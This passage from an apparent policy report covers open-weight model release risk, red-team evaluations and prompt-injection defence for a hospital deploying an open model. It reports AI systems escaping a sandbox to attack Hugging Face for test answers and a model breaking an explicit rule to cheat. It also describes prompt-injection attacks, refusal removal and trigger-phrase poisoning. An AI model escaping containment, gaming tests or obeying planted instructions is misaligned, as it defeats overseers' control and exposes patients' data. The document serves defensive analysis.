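| ProtocolQA | Errors in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers on the stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
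| TroubleshootingBench | Errors in unpublished procedures written by specialists | Worse | Clearly better |

On the free-response questions, the released model refused to answer and scored about zero, while the fine-tuned model beat the experts' score of roughly 20%. But the fine-tuned model was much worse than experts at finding errors in procedures, even after extra training for that task. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model matched o3 and beat DeepSeek R1 with a browser by about 3 to 5 points.

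Fine-tuning improved the model much less at cyber attacks. The team trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions and tested it on professional-level ones. Its score rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. On simulated computer networks, every model scored 0% unless the team gave it hints. The models failed mostly for general reasons, such as poor time management, clumsy use of tools and giving up too early.

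An attacker can also try repeatedly. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. They thought that many attempts might be practical for someone privately searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter anyone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities available in open-weight models without substantially advancing them, and this contributed to its decision to publish. An outside index of general ability from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, is consistent with this conclusion. The index, which combines many benchmarks, puts gpt-oss-120b at 140.8, below DeepSeek R1-0528 at 142.2 and the July 2025 version of Qwen3 Thinking at 145.8, both of which were already public. The uncertainty ranges overlap, but the scores don't suggest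 that gpt-oss was ahead.

The team put gpt-oss through malicious fine-tuning but tested the other open-weight models as released, which made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was. The study may have understated the risk in other ways, because the team used fairly little training data and simple tools, and didn't try restoring the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out. An attacker in 2027 will also have better tools to use with the same weights.

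### Objections to the test

The main objection is that each developer compares its model with the best one already available, so a series of small steps can each pass the test and still add up to a large one. Epoch's scores for five open-weight models show how this could happen.

| Model | Release | Epoch's score | Rise over the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 145.8 | |
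| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | 0.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 1.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 149.9 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | 1.7 |

Each rise is smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, so any of these developers could have said its model was about as good as the last one. Together the rises add up to almost 6 points in nine months, about 70% of the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The index measures general ability, but a test of dangerous abilities would have the same problem.

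OpenAI's team wrote that developers should consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, because a series of releases could otherwise push open-weight models to High or beyond without any clear jump. Under a marginal test, the least careful developer sets the standard for everyone, because a reckless release makes the next one look harmless. An absolute limit prevents this because it doesn't change when other developers publish.

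Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, also object that OpenAI judged its own model. It chose the tests, wrote the framework that defines High, and decided on the release without outside oversight. SecureBio's tests partly answer this complaint, but SecureBio didn't make the decision. Other developers don't have to publish any evaluation. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests, so outsiders could only take their word that the models were safe.

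When Meta released the small open-weight model Muse Glimmer in August 2026, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that independent directors would get the power to approve the safety criteria for releases, according to The Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*. This would be a partial remedy, because it would put a check on management but keep that check inside the company.

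### Lost safeguards matter more in larger models

Removing refusals from a model that knows little does little harm. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, from the research group FAR.AI, measures how this changes with size, using Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. For each model, the researchers multiplied two figures:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

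Accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge. Compliance is the share of openly harmful requests the model answers. The safety gap is how much the product of accuracy and compliance changes when someone removes the safeguards.

On biology, the intact Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of harmful requests, though the 70-billion-parameter model complied more often. Without safeguards, the models complied with up to 95%. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, which rose steadily with size, from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. Multiplying these accuracies by 95% compliance would give 0.52 for the smallest model and 0.81 for the largest.

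The figure for the smallest model is less alarming than it looks, because a model with no knowledge could reach 0.44 by always choosing the longest answer, a shortcut that O'Brien and colleagues noticed in the biology test. The rise in the figure with model size is better evidence of real knowledge. The formula also assumes, as the researchers acknowledge, that a model is as accurate on dangerous questions as on the harmless ones in the test. If it is less accurate, the formula overstates the danger. They tested only two model families, neither of which had safeguards designed to resist tampering.

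The most useful result for deciding whether to publish is that most intact models scored below 0.05 at every size, because larger models knew more but also refused more reliably. A developer who tested only intact models would see almost no increase in danger between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters.

### How far open-weight models lag

How much a release adds depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index, since January. Its earlier analysis found an average lag of three months, or 7 points, so the gap in general ability has not closed.

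In cybersecurity, the gap between open and closed models has narrowed to four to seven months, from six to ten months for most of 2025. UK AISI tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, from five months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse.

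Safeguards hardly interfered with these tests. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but complied after being asked again a few times. UK AISI also warns that its figures don't show whether open-weight models will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two closed models that made unusually large gains in April 2026.

The official test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 gives some evidence on that point. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives these results:

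| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on a test of turning software flaws into working attacks | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Average progress through the 32-step network attack | Step 11 | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |

On the first test, Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the target, the most serious outcome, in any of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average. But Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the institutes describe the results as preliminary.

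Whether Kimi K3 passes a marginal-risk test depends on the baseline. It adds little risk compared with closed models, which are far more capable. But anyone can switch off Kimi K3's safeguards, which outsiders cannot do with a closed model, and it was clearly stronger than the best earlier open-weight model. A developer who wants to know what attackers will be able to do without supervision should compare a new model with the best existing open-weight model.

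Scores also leave out price. At the developers' list prices, running the network attack once with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost UK AISI about $85. It estimates that a run would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus. A release can therefore add risk by making an existing attack cheaper to repeat, even if it adds no new ability.

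### Altered copies and misused closed models

In May 2026, Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models that people had altered by abliteration, a one-off edit to the weights that removes refusals. In 2024 there were about 600, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a report by the US broadcaster NPR carried by WXXI News. Özcan and colleagues had earlier counted hundreds of such versions of gpt-oss alone.

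These counts show how easy altered models are to find, but not how many people use them or for what. One model can appear many times, and developers cannot see what happens on other people's computers. NPR's evidence of harm is anecdotal. For example, someone in a chat room of Islamic State supporters claimed to have used an "uncensored" model to research explosives. NPR also reports legitimate uses, such as police simulating possible terrorist attacks.

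People misuse closed models too. A man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had used ChatGPT while preparing the attack. In October 2026, CBS News reported a recent disclosure that someone had misused Claude, Anthropic's closed model. A developer who assumes that closed models never help anyone do harm will overestimate the risk that publishing a model's weights adds.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) found that people could get much further with harmful tasks by dividing the work between a weak open-weight model and a strong closed one. Closed models therefore give some of the help that their safeguards are meant to withhold, which lowers the marginal risk of an open release. But an open model may also add more risk than its own scores suggest, if it can do the parts that closed models refuse. Another weak open-weight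 model adds little risk in this way, because attackers already have plenty of them.

### The dispute of 2026

The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 turned this question into a public dispute. The model nearly matched the leading US systems at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies accused of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*, citing the *New York Times*, reported that the White House preferred bans on specific models to a blanket ban.

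In response, companies signed an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, led the effort. PPC Land counted 77 signatories in late July. They came to include Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI, and the total later passed 270, according to *Победа открытых весов* ("Victory for Open Weights") in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The letter warned that restrictions could weaken competition and drive development out of the United States without guaranteeing safety.

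Anthropic was the only leading US developer that declined to sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained his position in a statement Anthropic published on 27 July. He called open-weight models without dangerous abilities "a public good" and wrote that the company had never advocated banning open-weight models. He also argued that stopping US businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate US businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them.

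He asked for three measures instead:

- The US should stop selling powerful chips and chip-making equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling.
- Governments should deter distillation on an industrial scale.
- Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should go through mandatory safety testing before release, with exemptions for less capable ones.

Amodei thinks that open-weight models may carry more risk than closed ones because developers can't monitor or withdraw them, but he wants the tests to determine whether they do. He accepts much of the letter but disputes that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He also says testing would have to be global to work, including in China. That would be difficult, though he thinks China has its own reasons to cooperate against AI-assisted biological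 weapons.

Yann LeCun, who formerly led AI research at Meta, replied on 22 November. According to NDTV, he accused Amodei of "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal" and said Amodei's aim was to stay in control. He compared this with the Ottoman Empire's restrictions on printing in Arabic script, which he said kept people from diverse knowledge. NDTV notes that the history is more complicated, since a press in Aleppo was printing in Arabic in 1706.

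LeCun's description doesn't fit the July statement, which rejects a ban. But his worry about control is partly justified even for Amodei's actual proposal. A compulsory test gives someone the power to stop a release, and a test that only large companies can afford to pass would favour them. Amodei's exemption for less capable models addresses part of this worry, but does little for a small company that builds a very capable model.

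Both camps have commercial motives. The Hindustan Times editorial *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* points out that Nvidia benefits when many small developers need chips, and that Amodei's remedies favour companies that already have the computing power. According to a *New York Times* report cited by The Decoder, Anthropic and OpenAI were also privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models, although OpenAI had signed the letter. These motives are a good reason to want independent tests, but they don't show which side is right about the risk.

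### What governments require before a release

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which companies submit their most advanced models for US government review. On 4 August, White House officials told companies that open-weight models would be exempt, according to unnamed people quoted in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, argued around the same time that a regulatory regime would strangle development and be out of date within 48 hours.

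Oddly, the exemption means the government will review closed models, which their developers can still correct or withdraw, but not open-weight models, which nobody can recall. Officials can still download and test an open-weight model after its release. The Kimi K3 assessment shows that they can sometimes test one before the weights are published, when the developer offers a hosted version first.

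The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (Toh and Jain, 2026, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*). Developers of such models must evaluate them and reduce serious risks, whether or not they publish the weights, but they don't need official approval before a release.

That threshold may miss most of the models in this debate. Epoch estimates that training took about 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations for gpt-oss-120b and 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5, roughly half the threshold. The European Commission can still classify models below it as posing systemic risk, but the law doesn't presume that they do. Developers get more capability from the same amount of computing each year, so a fixed threshold becomes a poorer guide to danger.

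### Releasing in stages

Some proposals offer options between publishing a model's weights to everyone and withholding them entirely. Toh and Jain want regulators to sort models into three tiers by what they can do, how independently they act, what they are for and how safe they have proved. Anyone could download models meant for learning. Researchers and businesses would register to use stronger ones, some of them as restricted downloads. The most capable would stay on monitored servers, available only to vetted organisations. If the criteria pointed to different tiers, the model would go into the highest one. Özcan and colleagues also suggest giving some weights only to verified users for approved purposes.

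Restricting downloads to verified users can fail if a single one of them leaks the weights. Toh and Jain also define their top tier partly by how close a model is to the most advanced systems. If regulators applied this literally, a model would drop to a lower tier as soon as better ones appeared, even though it was just as dangerous. To prevent this, regulators would need fixed thresholds for dangerous abilities.

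A developer could also offer a model as a hosted service first and publish the weights later. This could give defenders the kind of preparation time that UK AISI sees in the lag between closed and open-weight models, when defenders with access to the best closed systems can act before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards.

Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a bargain for leading US developers, who want legal permission to cooperate on security without breaking competition law. In exchange for that permission, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. Outside evaluators would judge whether a model is safe enough to publish, and smaller companies could plan around the schedule. The proposal doesn't address what happens when a Chinese developer publishes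 a stronger model that nobody has evaluated.

### Where the sides agree and where they part

Few people in this dispute object to publishing a model that can't give dangerous help even after someone has removed its safeguards and trained it further. On the published evidence, gpt-oss met this condition in August 2025. Amodei and the letter's signatories all oppose a general ban and want targeted rules to deal with distillation. Amodei sees a near-consensus on testing the most capable models, though the letter's supporters have welcomed a US policy that exempts open-weight ones.

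They disagree about models that do have dangerous abilities, and the question is whether spreading such an ability helps defenders more than attackers. If it does, withholding the weights makes people less safe, and the marginal-risk test counts the added harm but not the benefit to defenders. If it doesn't, releasing a model that passes the test can still be a mistake.

The answer probably differs by subject. In cybersecurity, the letter's supporters have a good example. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, and Hugging Face said it had defended itself with a Chinese open-weight model because closed models restrict cybersecurity work. Defenders can also use the same model to find and fix flaws in their own software before an attacker does.

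Biology is much less favourable to defenders. Amodei argues that a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while vaccines and other defences take years even in the best case. No experiment has shown that a current open-weight model can do this. But if a developer's worst-case test suggested that its model could, and no other open-weight model could, publishing the weights would be very hard to justify, because any benefit to defenders would come too late.

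## When is it justified to use an open-weight model for sensitive work?

A hospital that wants to run a published model needs to know whether it can process patients' letters with its own copy without outsiders manipulating the model into acting against the hospital. It doesn't have to decide whether the developer was right to publish the model, because people who want to misuse it already have copies.

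### The operator's threat model

The operator here is an organisation, such as a hospital, bank or ministry, that runs a model for its own staff and keeps its external safeguards on. The attacker is an outsider who controls some of the text the model reads, such as a letter, email attachment or web page.

Prompt injection is possible because the model receives the user's request and an outsider's letter as one stream of text, and only its training helps it distinguish instructions from the material it should work on. An attacker might want to extract confidential records, change what staff believe about a case, or trigger an action such as a payment. Triggering an action requires an agent, a model connected to tools that let it act, for example by sending email.

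The operator should assume that attackers know which model it uses, because few open-weight models are popular at any one time and suppliers often advertise which ones their products run on. The first hostile letter the hospital receives may therefore be the best of a thousand that the attacker tested on their own copy of the model.

### What running one's own copy gains and costs

Privacy is the clearest gain. With a hosted model, every letter goes to the provider's servers, and the hospital depends on the provider's contract and security. If the hospital runs its own copy, the letters can stay in the building, although an outsider who hijacks an agent with an email account could still make it send them out.

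A downloaded model also stays the same after the operator tests it, whereas providers change hosted models, sometimes for the worse. The downloaded model's weaknesses stay the same too, so an attack that works on it will keep working unless the operator adds a safeguard or switches models.

Inspection and fine-tuning matter less for most organisations. A hospital can record a model's internal activations and fine-tune the model on the hospital's own letters. But few hospitals employ people who can interpret activations, and fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data is harmless.

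In exchange, the operator takes over work that a provider would otherwise do, such as watching for suspicious requests, blocking accounts, and patching the software that loads and serves the model. In the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, the attacker got in by uploading a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in the code for processing datasets.

The operator also has to consider where the model came from. In SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*, Rohit Valia, chief executive of Tumeryk, calls model-sharing sites a meaningful supply-chain risk and urges organisations to test models for changed behaviour as well as flawed code. Hugging Face found no evidence that the July intruder had tampered with its public models. An operator can compare checksums, short codes calculated from a file, to check that a downloaded model matches the one the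 developer published. A matching checksum doesn't show that the developer's training data was clean. If someone poisoned that data so that a rare phrase triggers bad behaviour, a tester who doesn't know the phrase will probably miss the problem.

Finally, the operator usually gets a somewhat weaker model. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June 2026, and was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. A six-month lag hardly matters for tasks such as summarising letters.

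### The Hugging Face investigation

The July intrusion is also the best-known case of an organisation needing its own model. OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and another model with their safeguards off. According to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026), the models escaped from their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them, and attacked Hugging Face to find the test's answers.

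Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company investigated an intrusion using a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. The team wanted language models to reconstruct the timeline, find out which credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. They first sent the log to hosted commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Fortune (2026) identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

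Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours work that it says usually takes days. Neither the attacker's data nor the credentials in the log left Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face had begun containing the intrusion and reconstructing it with open models before OpenAI's team got in touch.

Supporters of open weights drew a broad lesson from this. Nvidia, which announced an Open Secure AI Alliance later that month, said that defenders who can't inspect, adapt and run advanced AI themselves are constrained when speed matters most. Hugging Face itself drew a narrower lesson. It advises defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready before an incident, and says the case is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

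The refusals are the weaker argument for open weights, because providers can fix them without releasing their weights. OpenAI and Anthropic already run programmes that control who may use their most cyber-capable models, and a defender who had obtained access beforehand might not have been refused. But the defender would still have sent the provider the credentials in the log, which they could avoid only by running a model on their own machines.

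CAISI's tests suggest why GLM-5.2 helped. It refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose, but none of ten tasks that involved building a working exploit step by step. Attackers benefit from this too. They also wrote much of the text in the log and may have planted instructions there, so the model analyzing it should not be able to change the systems under investigation.

### How often agents follow planted instructions

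CAISI tested GLM-5.2 much as a hospital would run it, on its own servers and without extra filters. The model worked as an agent in a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents. CAISI hid instructions for four malicious tasks there, using three different hiding places. For each model, the evaluators tried 31 public attacks in practice scenarios, then used the most effective one in new scenarios. GLM-5.2 never carried out the attacker's task.

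CAISI then used an automated system that searched for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open-weight models tested, but fewer than the US closed models. This second test is better evidence, but it covered only one task and one hiding place. The comparison also favours the closed models somewhat, since CAISI tested them with the filters their providers run. A hospital could add filters to GLM-5.2, which might narrow the gap.

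*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports how often human attackers succeeded in the largest published contest, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The models included closed ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and open-weight ones from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Meta. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. In one scenario, a planted instruction made an assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

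Attackers succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The most vulnerable model was a closed one. The entrants could see the conversation and knew which tool call they had to provoke. Real attackers often lack this information, and Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But the entrants couldn't adapt an attack over several turns, and the rates count every trial run as an attempt, including runs that entrants didn't submit for judging.

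CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the reverse. Anyone running a weaker model therefore has to worry about attacks developed against more robust ones.

Dziemian and colleagues gave each developer the attacks that had succeeded against its own models, which the developer can use to train a better version. A hospital running a fixed copy doesn't benefit until it switches to a newer version. The researchers also published 95 attacks that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen model but on none of the closed models. Anyone running that Qwen model should test it against these attacks.

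The most recent figures suggest a much wider gap between open and closed models. Gray Swan, the company that ran the contest, publishes safety test results, including how often an attacker hijacks an agent within 15 attacks. Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon did best, at 2.3%, and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a rate of 64.7% for Kimi K3.1 Pro from Moonshot, which also develops open-weight models.

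Gray Swan also held a general contest in November 2026 to break the safeguards of 24 models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists success rates per attempt from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for the same Nemotron model. Gray Swan developed many of its tests with Nvidia, but favouritism is unlikely to explain the results, since Nvidia's model came last in both contests. These results cover only a handful of open-weight models, and CAISI found large differences among them. An operator should check the results for the specific model it plans to use, because "open-weight" is a poor guide to robustness.

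### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

Suppose a hostile letter has a 1% chance of hijacking the hospital's model. If an attacker sends 100 such letters and each succeeds or fails independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The table gives this chance for other success rates, including the lowest (0.5%) and highest (8.5%) in the 13-model contest.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
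|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 8.5% | 59% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

An attacker can send a thousand emails for almost no money. If the model is ten times as robust, the attacker needs ten times as many emails for the same chance of success.

The same formula can turn Gray Swan's 15-attack figures into rough rates per attack.

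| Model | Hijacked within 15 attacks | Implied rate per attack | Implied chance within 100 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | 0.16% | 14% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | 6.7% | 99.9% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | 17% | Nearly 100% |

Independence is a strong assumption, because it means every letter has the same chance of working whatever happened to the letters before it. Suppose instead that one wording in a hundred always works on the hospital's model and the rest never do. A wording chosen at random still has a 1% chance of working, but resending it after it fails will never help. The 63% figure is therefore far too high for an attacker who sends the same letter 100 times, whose chance of success is still 1%.

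But attackers usually revise wordings that fail, and those who rehearse on their own copy of the model can send only wordings that already work. Each of their letters might then have a 50% chance of success, and the hospital would see one or two letters instead of a hundred. A hospital can also make the attempts less independent, to its own advantage, by blocking a sender after the first suspicious letter.

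In the contest, the success rate was roughly constant. The number of successful attacks on every model rose almost in a straight line with the number of attempts, so the entrants neither ran out of ideas nor became much more efficient. But this is an average over hundreds of people and dozens of scenarios, and it doesn't show that one attacker's chances against one target stay constant.

The expected number of successes doesn't depend on independence at all. If n hostile letters each have a chance p of working, an average of n × p will work, however their results are related. If a successful letter can do damage of at most L, then

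expected damage ≤ n × p × L

Attackers largely decide n, and they also influence p because they write the letters. The operator has the most control over L, through what it allows the model to do.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the hospital receives 100 letters a year containing planted instructions, and each has a 1% chance of hijacking an agent that can email any of 20,000 patient records to anyone. On average, one letter a year would succeed, and it could expose all 20,000 records. A model ten times as robust would cut the expected exposure to 2,000 records a year. Keeping the weaker model but letting the agent see only the record of the patient named in the letter would cut it to one. The hospital should therefore design the system for a model that will sometimes follow planted instructions, and treat a more robust model as a useful addition.

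### Conditions for using the model

Permissions come first, and software outside the model has to enforce them. If an agent doesn't need to delete messages, its account shouldn't be able to. The model can ignore an instruction in the prompt, such as "never send records outside the hospital". Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes tests in which the security company Irregular explicitly forbade GLM-5.3 to output code from memory. The model repeatedly did so anyway, even though nobody was attacking it.

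The operator should also keep untrusted text away from any component that can take actions. For example, one model reads an incoming letter and may output only one of eight department names, which an ordinary program checks against a list. A second component then forwards the letter to that department without reading it. An attacker who hijacks the first model can send a letter to the wrong department but can't make the system write an email, because a choice among eight names carries only three bits of information. This design works for sorting letters and filling in forms, but drafting a reply requires free text, so people have to check replies.

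People should approve any step that the hospital can't reverse, such as a payment or an email to an outside address. Attackers in the contest could make an agent act and then hide the action in its reply, so an approver who reads only the agent's description of its plan may approve something else. The approval screen should take the recipient, attachments and text directly from the program that will carry out the action. Staff who confirm 300 routine messages a day will stop reading them, so steps that the hospital can undo should go through without approval. Deleting a message can be one of those steps if deleted messages stay in a recoverable folder for a month.

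Filters lower p. Suppose a filter catches 90% of hostile letters, and its misses are independent of which letters hijack the model. The 1% rate then falls to 0.1%, and the chance of at least one success in 100 letters falls from 63% to about 10%. But attackers can also rehearse against published filters, as Nasr and colleagues did, and will then send letters that get past both the filter and the model.

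The operator has to keep its own logs, because no provider does. They should record what the model read, what it wrote and what the surrounding programs did. Logs let the hospital notice repeated attempts by the same sender and let investigators work out what the attacker reached, but they don't prevent the first successful attack. The logs contain patients' data, so they need the same protection as medical records.

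The operator's tests should include attacks that the testers designed for this system. Test results apply to one configuration, so the operator should retest after every change to the model, its tools, its filters or its standing instructions, including compressing the model to fit a cheaper computer. CAISI tested a compressed version of GLM-5.2, because Z.ai seems to serve that version, and warned that results from hosted versions of the model might differ, especially on security.

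Before launch, the operator should write down the worst an attacker could do by controlling everything the model outputs, and decide whether it could accept that. This requires checking that the limits on the model work. OpenAI's sandbox had one route to the internet, and the models found a flaw in it. In a later test by UK AISI, a misconfigured router gave models unintended direct access to protected parts of a simulated network.

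### How this compares with official advice

CAISI's findings support the conditions about testing. Its researchers say that security tests must keep changing because attackers keep finding new methods, and that comparing models can help users judge each one's risks before adopting it. They call secure deployment an ongoing challenge, since attackers succeeded against every model in the contest. CAISI also found that attackers could more easily trick agents built on DeepSeek's models than those built on leading US models into sending phishing emails, running malware and handing over login details. Limiting permissions blocks all three if the agent has no mail account, can't run programs and has no access to login details.

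The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments because, according to its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, progress in AI changes the risk calculation for every organisation. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two closed OpenAI models, with their safeguards disabled, took over a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run. The newer model took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168. Haigh warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended network. The simulated company also had no security staff watching.

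The models in that test started with network access but no login credentials. A hospital's email agent would have both, so an attacker who hijacked a capable one could use it to attack the network from inside. Open-weight models are getting better at such attacks. Irregular's researchers found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once, the best result they had recorded for an open-weight model. They advise organisations to test how reliably a model obeys restrictions before giving it broader access or autonomy, and to be more careful the better it is at hacking.

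The official findings give less direct support for separating text from actions or for requiring human approval. The case for those conditions comes from the arithmetic and would be weaker if someone built a model that attackers couldn't hijack.

### Two systems compared

Suppose the hospital is considering two uses of the same open-weight model. In the first, the model summarises an incoming letter for the doctor who will read it. In the second, it manages a shared mailbox, where it answers routine messages, forwards records and deletes messages it classifies as junk.

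| | Records summariser | Mailbox agent |
|---|---|---|
| What it can read | One letter at a time | Every message and attached record |
| What it can do | Display text to a doctor | Send to any address, and delete |
| Human check | The doctor reads the summary before acting | None before a message goes out |
| Worst result of one successful attack | A misleading summary of that letter | Records sent to a stranger, messages lost for good |
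| Meets the conditions | Yes, with the precautions below | No |

An attacker could still make the summariser omit a warning or invent a diagnosis. Someone who writes a letter can already put false statements in it, so hijacking the model gives them fairly little extra power if it sees only that letter. They gain much more if the model also summarises the patient's earlier records, because they could then hide an allergy that another doctor had recorded. The hospital can limit this by summarising each document separately and showing the original beside the summary. It should also display summaries as plain text, since a program that automatically loads images or links could send confidential details to an outside address.

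With those precautions, even a fairly weak model can be justified for the summariser. Ordinary errors will probably cause more trouble than attacks, because the model may leave out something important from a letter that contains no attack. The hospital should measure how often this happens on its own letters before relying on the summaries. If doctors stop opening the originals, they remove the human check, which is much of the reason for thinking the system safe.

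The mailbox agent fails because a single message from a stranger could lead to an irreversible action. The best closed model wouldn't fix this. At the rate implied for Gemini 4 Argon, 100 hostile emails a year would still lead to an average of 0.16 successful attacks a year. If one attack could reach all 20,000 records, the expected exposure would be about 3,100 records a year. The hospital would also have to send its mail to an outside provider.

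A redesigned agent could pass. It would sort messages into fixed categories, draft replies for staff to send, open only the record a staff member had selected, and move junk to a folder where it stays for a month. Staff would save less time than with the original agent because they would still have to read and send each reply. A hospital that finds this too slow may want to let the agent send some messages itself, starting with those that contain no patient data and go to addresses already on file, where the worst result is an embarrassing email.
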